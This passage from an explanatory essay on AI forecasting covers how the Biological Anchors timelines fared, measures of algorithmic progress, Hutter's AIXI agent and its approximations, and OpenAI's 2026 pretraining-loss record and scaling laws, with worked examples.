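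### How the forecast fared

Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. Her inputs implied growth of 3.6-fold a year, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years. Her forecasts for spending and prices were fairly close, though she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her largest error by far was in algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of 1.3-fold.

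Some critics thought Cotra's inputs were too optimistic. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) predicted that the price of computation would halve only every three to four years, or even more slowly. Epoch AI now reports a 1.49-fold yearly improvement for AI chips, which means a halving in about 1.7 years. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use only $35 million of compute. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model, which gave just a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070. By 2023, new data had already overtaken some of those inputs.

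Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022. In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extended version of the model in which AI helps speed up its own development, with a median of 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox later put Epoch AI's measurements into Davidson's version and got 2030. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast close to current ones.

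### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and finding out how much compute successive methods need to reach it. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained leading image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had. The compute required halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year.

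Cotra chose a slower rate than this for transformative AI. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on an image benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the others.

Later research showed that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Astral Codex Ten explains that matching AlexNet had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while many remained for the most advanced systems. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a fixed result halves in less than eight months. That rate may be too low, since Epoch AI's later best guess is a tenfold gain a year.

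Part of the disagreement is about whether a new algorithm helps models of every size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes experiments by a team at the University of Chicago. The team trained a small, 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added well-known improvements. For each improvement, they calculated the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the model would have needed to reach the same prediction error without it.

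Three changes gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold: layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range), a better way of encoding word order, and a faster method of computing attention (the operation by which a language model relates each word to the others). Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no training gain in models of this size, although it became important in much larger ones.

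The biggest improvement in the team's review was the transformer, the attention-based network design behind today's language models. It gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale but little or none in small models. Josephson estimates that improvements that depend on scale in this way account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. If so, a developer whose supply of chips stopped growing would find it much harder to discover the most valuable algorithms. This dependence on scale may also help explain why the image-recognition study found slow progress, since a model that only has to match AlexNet is too small to benefit from such improvements.

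Davidson disagrees, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress did not slow as the number of truly large training runs fell. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of advanced chips, enough to reveal many effects of scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek provides evidence for both views. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, to train Llama 3.1. Better algorithms can therefore make up for a shortage of hardware, but the improvements that helped DeepSeek most were those that work best at scale.

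The Chicago experiments are too limited to settle this. The team tested one small model and relied on published work to judge what happens in larger ones. They also left out reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which now account for much of the improvement in AI.

### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and early writer on the risks of superintelligence, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that people have often foreseen an invention without being able to say when it would arrive. Two years before the first powered flight, some thought it was fifty years away. He also considered the anchors irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review summarizes his argument that nature's algorithms are no guide to how efficient engineers' algorithms will be, and that natural selection among worms has little in common with scientists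 designing software. In his view, a new kind of AI could make all the compute estimates obsolete.

In Yudkowsky's essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imagined Open Philanthropy replies that the model already has a term for algorithmic progress and is not very sensitive to it. That was a poor defence because this term turned out to matter most. Karnofsky offers a better one in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Cotra describes a crude and expensive way to build transformative AI. If it would work and developers will be able to afford it by some date, a cleverer method could only bring that date forward.

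That argument depends less on whether engineers will imitate biology than on whether the most expensive anchors would be enough and will become affordable. Affordability depends heavily on Cotra's hardware forecast, as the 2022 comment on her draft pointed out. Under her more conservative assumptions, developers would not come close to the evolution anchor this century.

By early 2026, no new paradigm had displaced neural networks trained at scale, and progress continued to follow compute fairly smoothly. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would probably arrive before 2050, either because existing methods worked sooner than Cotra expected or because someone found better ones. Astral Codex Ten judges this argument broadly right. It also finds that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date as all six, because the high and low anchors cancel out, so the median depends little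 on the evolution and genome anchors.

Cotra doubted that engineers would need as much computation as evolution used. Much of the testing in natural selection is wasted, because the size of a population depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, and luck often decides which of them survive. A developer can use fewer candidates and test them on exactly the ability required. By her estimate, AlphaStar learned to play a complex strategy game using less computation in its entire training than evolution used in one second. But her figure for evolution leaves out whatever happened before neurons existed, and simulating an early animal's DNA might take more computation than simulating its few neurons. She left the anchor at 10^41 partly for that reason.

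A more practical objection is that enough compute does not guarantee the right software. Karnofsky notes that developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to give a model a vast number of tries at the skill they want, and that arranging these tries for scientific research could be prohibitively hard. He replies that useful but less capable AI would attract money and talent, and that researchers would have decades to fix whatever was missing. Epoch AI adds that many successful algorithms were decades old before researchers had enough compute to make them work well. The progress of language models since 2020 supports this reply, but it can't show that the same will hold for every ability a transformative model needs.

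Cotra's statistics also drew criticism because she gave a wide range for the compute requirement but single values for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. The 2022 comment argued that this made the final forecast look too certain, and that correcting it would, on balance, move the forecast later. A reader replied that more uncertainty would also raise the chance of an early arrival. On present evidence, the reader's point was more important, because the model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

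### From compute to measured performance

Nobody can check Cotra's estimate of the compute requirement until someone builds transformative AI, but forecasters have since gained a measure they can check with each new model. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. Time horizons reflect the combined effect of hardware, algorithms and training methods, so forecasters can extend the trend without estimating each of these separately or comparing a computer with a brain.

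In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who leads the AI Futures Project, publisher of AI 2027, calls METR's time-horizon trend for coding tasks the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate programming, despite its flaws. In April 2026 he estimated that the time horizon was doubling every four months. He moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

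METR's time horizon differs from Cotra's effective horizon, which is how much experience goes into one piece of feedback during training, but comparing the two gives some evidence on her largest uncertainty. By early 2026 models could complete tasks that take people hours, although most of their initial training was predicting the next word. Skills learned over short horizons evidently carry over considerably to longer tasks, as Cotra had thought possible. Later training on whole tasks also contributed, so the models' success doesn't show that short horizons would be enough on their own.

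Extending the trend still requires a judgement about what time horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo had assumed that full automation of coding would require AI to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He reduced the three years to one after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

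## AIXI: ideal software with unlimited hardware

Bostrom and Cotra estimated how much hardware a human-level mind needs and assumed that researchers would find the software. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind, instead assumed unlimited computing power and asked what program would be enough. His answer is a mathematical agent called AIXI, which he first described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000).

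Hutter (2003) explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would not by itself make AI trivial. A program could play perfect chess by checking every possible game, but driving a car or surviving in the wild would still be hard because nobody has stated exactly what those problems are. Hutter proposed a general statement in which an agent in an unknown world repeatedly takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. The agent has to collect as much reward as possible. AIXI does this by combining a prediction method with a planning method.

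### Predicting with every program

AIXI makes predictions using Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. This method treats every computer program that could have produced the observations so far as a hypothesis about the world. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The method discards programs that contradict new observations and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

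In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue it with 10, following the rule 2k, but the formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. If the first rule took 20 bits to write as a program and the second took 60, Solomonoff induction would favour 10 over 58 by 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to one. This is a numerical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits.

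Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) prove in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* that if the world follows some computable rule, the total expected squared error of the method's predictions never exceeds K × ln 2. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the world (its Kolmogorov complexity). For a world with a 1,000-bit description, the total stays below about 693 however long the agent runs, so serious errors must eventually become rare.

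This guarantee covers how much data the agent needs but ignores computing time. Hutter's example is a message encrypted with RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a large number. AIXI would need very little data to learn to read such messages because "factor the number, then decrypt" is a short program, even though it might take longer than the age of the universe to run.

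### Planning with the predictions

Decision theory had already solved the problem of acting well in a known world, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains. Hutter replaced the known world with Solomonoff's weighted mixture of possible worlds. At step t, AIXI chooses the action

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ.

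- a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at each step.
- m is the number of further steps the agent looks ahead.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. It takes a program q and the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.
- The last sum is the combined weight of all programs that reproduce the past and lead to one particular future.
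- Each of the other sums adds up the possible observations and rewards at one step. Each "max" selects the best action at that step, and "arg max" returns the action to take now.

To see how the two parts work together, suppose a machine has two buttons and only three programs could describe it. The programs' lengths are invented.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Button A pays | Button B pays |
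|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 3 |

The agent presses A and receives 1 point, which rules out program 2. The remaining weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so program 1 has a probability of 80% and program 3 has 20%. Pressing A again will earn 1 point. Pressing B will earn 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points on average, so with one press left the agent should choose A.

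With ten presses left, staying with A earns 10 points. If the agent tries B first, it has a 20% chance of discovering that B pays 3 every time, which would earn 30. Otherwise it loses one turn and earns 9 from A:

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2

The agent therefore presses B. Its designers don't need to program it to be curious, because an agent that plans far enough ahead accounts for the value of what it could learn.

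### A measure of intelligence

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ, from 0 to 1. Simpler environments count more. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. A crude learner that records which actions have led to reward would score higher. AIXI has the highest possible score because Hutter designed it to maximise this sum. Legg and Hutter were less sure how people would score. They might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

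Genewein and colleagues use the universal intelligence measure informally to put AGI, ASI and AIXI on one scale, with AIXI as the limit that any real ASI could only approach. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a program can get closer to the true score but never calculate it exactly, so the measure is hard to turn into a practical test.

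### The cost

No computer could run AIXI, however large. It would have to know which programs eventually produce the right output, and no algorithm can settle that for every program. Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps per decision. It works as follows:

1. Before starting, search all possible proofs up to a chosen length. Keep each program for which a proof shows that it never overestimates its own future reward.
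2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. At each decision, run every remaining program for up to t steps. Each one outputs an action and an estimate of the reward to come. If a program runs out of time, its estimate counts as zero.
4. Take the action with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, judged by these estimates, as any program within the same limits that passes the proof test. But each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so a decision takes about t × 2^l steps. For 100-bit programs that run for a single step each, on a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second:

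2^100 ≈ 1.27 × 10^30 steps

1.27 × 10^30 ÷ 10^18 ≈ 1.27 × 10^12 seconds ≈ 40,000 years

A hundred bits is only about 12 characters of text, and a program can't calculate anything useful in one step. The proof search happens only once but takes far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Even a search limited to 200-bit proofs would take around 10^39 years.

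Growth in computing power would barely help. If effective compute grew tenfold a year for ten years, as in Genewein and colleagues' projection, AIXItl could handle programs 33 bits longer, or about four characters. Hutter acknowledged that the factor of 2^l was unreasonably large, but argued that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". Nearly all the practical difficulty lies in those questions. AIXI specifies what ideal software should achieve, but not how to find good hypotheses and plans without trying them all.

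### A version that runs

Veness and colleagues built a practical approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI, by replacing the two parts that need the most computation. MC-AIXI considers only models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and it gives more weight to simpler models. To plan, it samples possible futures instead of checking them all.

The agent started each task without being given the rules. With enough experience, it played close to optimally on eight small problems, including mazes, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, rock-paper-scissors against a predictable one, and a poker game with three cards. It ran on an ordinary workstation of the time and took between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds per decision. Learning was slow, taking 500,000 cycles of action and response for tic-tac-toe and 5 million for the poker game.

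The hardest test was a version of Pacman in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to handle real images or sound, because its models were too simple. They also had to make it explore at random, because calculating the exact value of exploration still took too much computation. The experiment shows that the theory can guide the design of a working agent, but only with a far narrower class of hypotheses than all possible programs.

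### Pretraining as an approximate predictor

Large neural networks offer a much richer class of hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues argue in *From AGI to ASI* that pretraining on internet-scale data can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor that improves with scale.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) summarises a mathematical result about networks trained on sequences from many different sources. If such a network minimises its average prediction error perfectly, it will predict as if it were weighing up all the sources by how common they are and how well they fit the sequence so far. It can adapt to a new sequence without any change to its weights, which is one explanation of how language models learn from examples in a prompt. If the sources were all computable processes, with simpler ones more common, the network would be performing Solomonoff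 induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training networks on the output of programs run on universal Turing machines. They found that such data can teach general strategies for prediction.

AIXI also plans, so Genewein and colleagues conclude that developers should add explicit planning to the trained predictor, including search at test time. The predictor might also do much of the planning itself. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an ideal agent that predicts how much reward each action will bring instead of predicting the whole environment, and proves that it comes close to optimal behaviour in the long run. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether today's agents plan well enough, and whether reinforcement learning already teaches models to plan implicitly. They call their arguments "neither complete nor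 conclusive".

Real training is never perfect. Li and Teng prove that a small shortfall in training does little harm on average but can be disastrous in rare environments. Suppose a predictor falls short of the ideal by 0.001 bits, and the environment has a complexity of 30 bits. The ideal predictor's total squared error would be at most about 21, but the imperfect one's could reach about a million, up to a constant factor. A network can perform very badly in situations that almost never occur in training, with hardly any effect on its average error. This is a serious weakness in a theoretical case for superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to solve unusual problems. Li and Teng suggest adding training data for rare but important tasks. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports Tom Sterkenburg's more general finding that no computable approximation can keep any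 of the ideal predictor's optimality properties.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reject the comparison between language models and Solomonoff induction. They argue that next-word training fits a model to its data without giving it any preference for short programs. They tested 26 language models of 0.8 to 35 billion parameters on digit sequences from a set of about 178,000 programs, and compared them with a simple method based on counting symbols. A mixture of predictors that gave this method a tenth of its weight could never fall more than 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 symbols, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model 36.5. Over longer sequences, the gap stopped growing for three models, as it would for a mixture with a smaller weight on the counting method, but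 it kept growing for others.

These results are evidence against the idea that any language model is already close to Solomonoff induction. They are weaker evidence about the largest systems, which have many more parameters and can write and run programs to test a hypothesis. Zenil and colleagues consider systems such as Fable and Astra better candidates because, in their view, these are no longer purely statistical models.

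### Objections to the ideal

A program's length depends on its language, so AIXI's weights depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. This choice matters little for prediction in the long run. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed-length interpreter, so switching machines adds only a constant to the number of errors. Legg and Hutter expected the constant to be small for reasonable machines.

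Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that no such reassurance exists for an agent that acts. In the example with two buttons, suppose a different machine has a 1-bit program in which pressing A gives 1 point but pressing B ends all rewards forever. After the first press of A, this program has a probability of 16/21. With n presses left, trying B is worth about n/3 points, while staying with A is worth n. The agent will press A forever, and since all the remaining programs predict the same rewards for A, it will never learn whether B was safe. Leike and Hutter proved that a suitable machine can make AIXI follow almost any fixed policy in this way, and can make it score close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure when the measure is defined using another machine. They called the measure "entirely subjective". *Nonparametric General Reinforcement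 Learning* (2016) adds a choice of weights that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

Machines like these are contrived, but researchers have not found a principled way to exclude them. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. This can guarantee good long-run results on any machine, but the agent would have to take actions it knows are probably dangerous. Genewein and colleagues suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible. This would help the agent predict anything the data covers, but not the effect of pressing a button that nobody has pressed.

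Critics also question whether average performance over all computable worlds is worth maximising, when people need AI that works in this one. Genewein and colleagues reply that a narrower set of worlds would require strong assumptions about which to include, and that a different choice of machine could shift the weights towards relevant worlds. The second reply makes the choice of machine more important. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's focus on decisions in many environments but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor, on which the weights depend.

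AIXI also cannot represent itself. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable, so none of its hypotheses contains an AIXI agent. It therefore treats itself as outside the world and cannot correctly model another AIXI agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they predict. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The theory uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, to let agents reason about each other without an endless regress.

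This changes how the ideal agent behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An embedded agent facing an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues note that AI systems built from the same base model would be similar in this way. Their theory treats the agent as part of its world, but it still requires unlimited computing power.

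## OpenAI's prediction-error record: learning from very large datasets

If pretraining is a rough approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, a developer can track progress by measuring how well each new model predicts data it wasn't trained on. OpenAI published such measurements on 22 November 2026 for models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from a single process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

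The figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. Pachocki accepted that disadvantage because he wants AI developers to adopt common limits based partly on prediction error. Under the proposal, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes it, each company would stop at a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's own curve.

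### What the numbers mean

A base model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss on a single token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

Suppose a line of code starts with "return" and continues with "total / count". The probabilities here are invented.

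| Next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(p) |
|---|---|---|
| total | 20% | 1.61 |
| / | 50% | 0.69 |
| count | 60% | 0.51 |

(1.61 + 0.69 + 0.51) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.94

If the model had given "count" a probability of 90%, the average would have been 0.80. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, points out that this measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

OpenAI tested its base models on a fixed sample of its own source code that it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists approximate scores, which the table converts into two other forms. The "typical probability" is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. The last column is the size to which an ideal compression program could shrink a million tokens using the model's predictions. A better predictor compresses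 more because it gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, and tokens with higher probabilities take fewer bits to store.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | A million tokens, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 179 kilobytes |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 164 kilobytes |
| A newer model | 0.76 | 47% | 137 kilobytes |

These small differences add up because they apply to every token. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a fall of 0.15 per token adds up to 15, so the newer model gives the correct passage a probability about 3 million (e^15) times as high as GPT-4 does.

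### Scaling laws

Developers spend heavily on pretraining because loss has fallen in a regular way as models, datasets and computing budgets have grown. Formulas that describe this are called scaling laws. Kaplan was the first author of the best-known early paper on them, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which came from work at OpenAI. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised its conclusions in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models. Their formula is

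L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A, B, α and β are constants. The DeepMind team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. DeepMind trained two models with roughly the same amount of compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion and learned from 1.4 trillion.

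Gopher: 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.93

Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, and the formula gives it the lower loss because Gopher was trained on far too little data. Chinchilla also did better on most tests of ability.

The two papers disagreed about how to use additional compute. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with ten times the compute can multiply the size of the model and the amount of data by any two factors whose product is ten. The 2020 paper recommended a model about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as much data. The 2022 paper recommended increasing both about 3.2-fold, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 before the second paper, using fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to the training schedule,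 which the earlier experiments had not adjusted to the length of each run. This made extra data look less useful than it is.

Developers now train models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. A small model costs less to run, so a company that expects heavy use will train one for longer. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that leading models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the 2022 standard.

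The formula implies diminishing returns. If a developer divides compute optimally, each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining loss above the floor. Starting from 0.30 above the floor, three successive tenfold increases would lower the loss by 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the loss should therefore fall more slowly each year. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, though they cite cases where simple ones break down.

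### The break in February 2026

OpenAI's loss began falling faster in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted 13 OpenAI models by release date and fitted two straight lines. (Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the Biological Anchors report, now works at METR.) Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate, but would take less than one at the later rate. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

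One possible cause is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its technical problems, it could apply all that research together and use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were also long enough for another of the largest training runs, which outsiders think take three or four months. gw does not claim to be sure of this account, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

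Anthropic's curve somewhat supports this explanation. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A company with no backlog would show a smaller jump. But some acceleration at both companies would also suggest a shared cause, such as larger clusters or AI help with research. The two companies used different test data, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

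The acceleration could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects the graph's shape is such an artefact. The post expresses doubt about this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. It also raises the problem of tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o in 2024. If the new tokenizer cuts the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each prediction covers more text, and a model no better than GPT-4 would score 0.96 instead of 0.91. If uncorrected, a difference of that size would hide about two years of progress at the earlier rate and make the flat period look flatter than it was, but it would not explain a fall among later models that share a tokenizer.

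Ord's other concern is that the test consists of code, and recent models train on more code, so a model could improve at predicting code without improving much at anything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested something close to this on models whose weights anyone can download. He measured their loss on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which he used. That makes the choice of code less worrying, although OpenAI's training data could differ from the open models'.

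Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training compute in place of dates. This would show whether OpenAI used far more compute on each model in 2026 or got more learning out of each operation. Without compute figures, even the size of the improvement is unclear, because it depends on the floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.3, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed a quarter of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.6, about half. Using the exponents from the 2022 formula, which may not apply to this code, removing a quarter would take about 6 times as much effective compute, and removing half would take about 70 times as much.

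### From lower loss to new abilities

Pachocki argues for tracking loss because models soon score close to the maximum on a new benchmark and researchers have to write a harder one, whereas loss has provided the same scale for years. He also argues that new abilities have reliably followed each fall in loss. According to KIberblick's summary, GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could usefully reason step by step in writing, which made the later reasoning models possible. Models below 0.8 brought large advances in computer security and mathematics. When OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

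Pachocki expects more abilities that change the field to appear when the loss is between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at the rate it has since February, a model could go from 0.76 to that range in about five or six months. He doesn't know what the abilities will be, and thinks perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. He considers a burst of progress in AI research itself conceivable as early as 2027.

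This record is good evidence that OpenAI's models have become more capable as their loss has fallen, but it helps little in predicting any particular ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki matched the levels to the abilities afterwards, and the models also differed in several other ways, including their later training.

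The timing of changes in loss also poorly matches the timing of changes in capability. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet AI improved at a faster rate over much of that period. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around when companies introduced reasoning models. The fourth measure, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, there was no matching change in the trend of two broad capability indexes, METR's own and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score.

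Three METR researchers have proposed an explanation for this mismatch, which Techkoll describes. Models differ both in how well they predict and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Improving the second skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss, and the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI. They presented this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than METR's full reports.

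*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining loss is measured. Techkoll reports that Kaplan described the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning brought big gains in capability and almost no change in loss.

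Ivanov tried to separate the two sources of progress. He fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models that were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The formula predicts each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year overall for the best open-weight models.

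6.9 ÷ 13.3 ≈ 52%

So about half of the progress would have continued without any improvement in loss, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The formula fitted the data well, but Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. The result would probably change if developers could no longer improve their base models, since they would put more effort into everything else. According to Lorica, Kaplan raises a similar concern about Pachocki's proposed limits, because a cap on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

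A single average can also hide differences between kinds of writing. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) criticised the usual practice of reporting one perplexity figure for a mixture of many kinds, and built a benchmark that measures 546 of them separately. OpenAI's sample has the opposite problem of covering only one kind. Ivanov gives an extreme example of a model whose loss doesn't reflect its ability. If a model gave the letter Z a probability of zero, it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but it could still be arbitrarily capable.

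### The supply of text

The scaling formula has a term for data, but the supply of human-written text is limited. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the stock of public human text, adjusted for quality, at about 300 trillion tokens. They expected developers to exhaust it sometime between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if they heavily overtrained their models.

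A rough calculation gives a similar date. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would suit a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training it would take

6 × (1.5 × 10^13) × (3 × 10^14) = 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP

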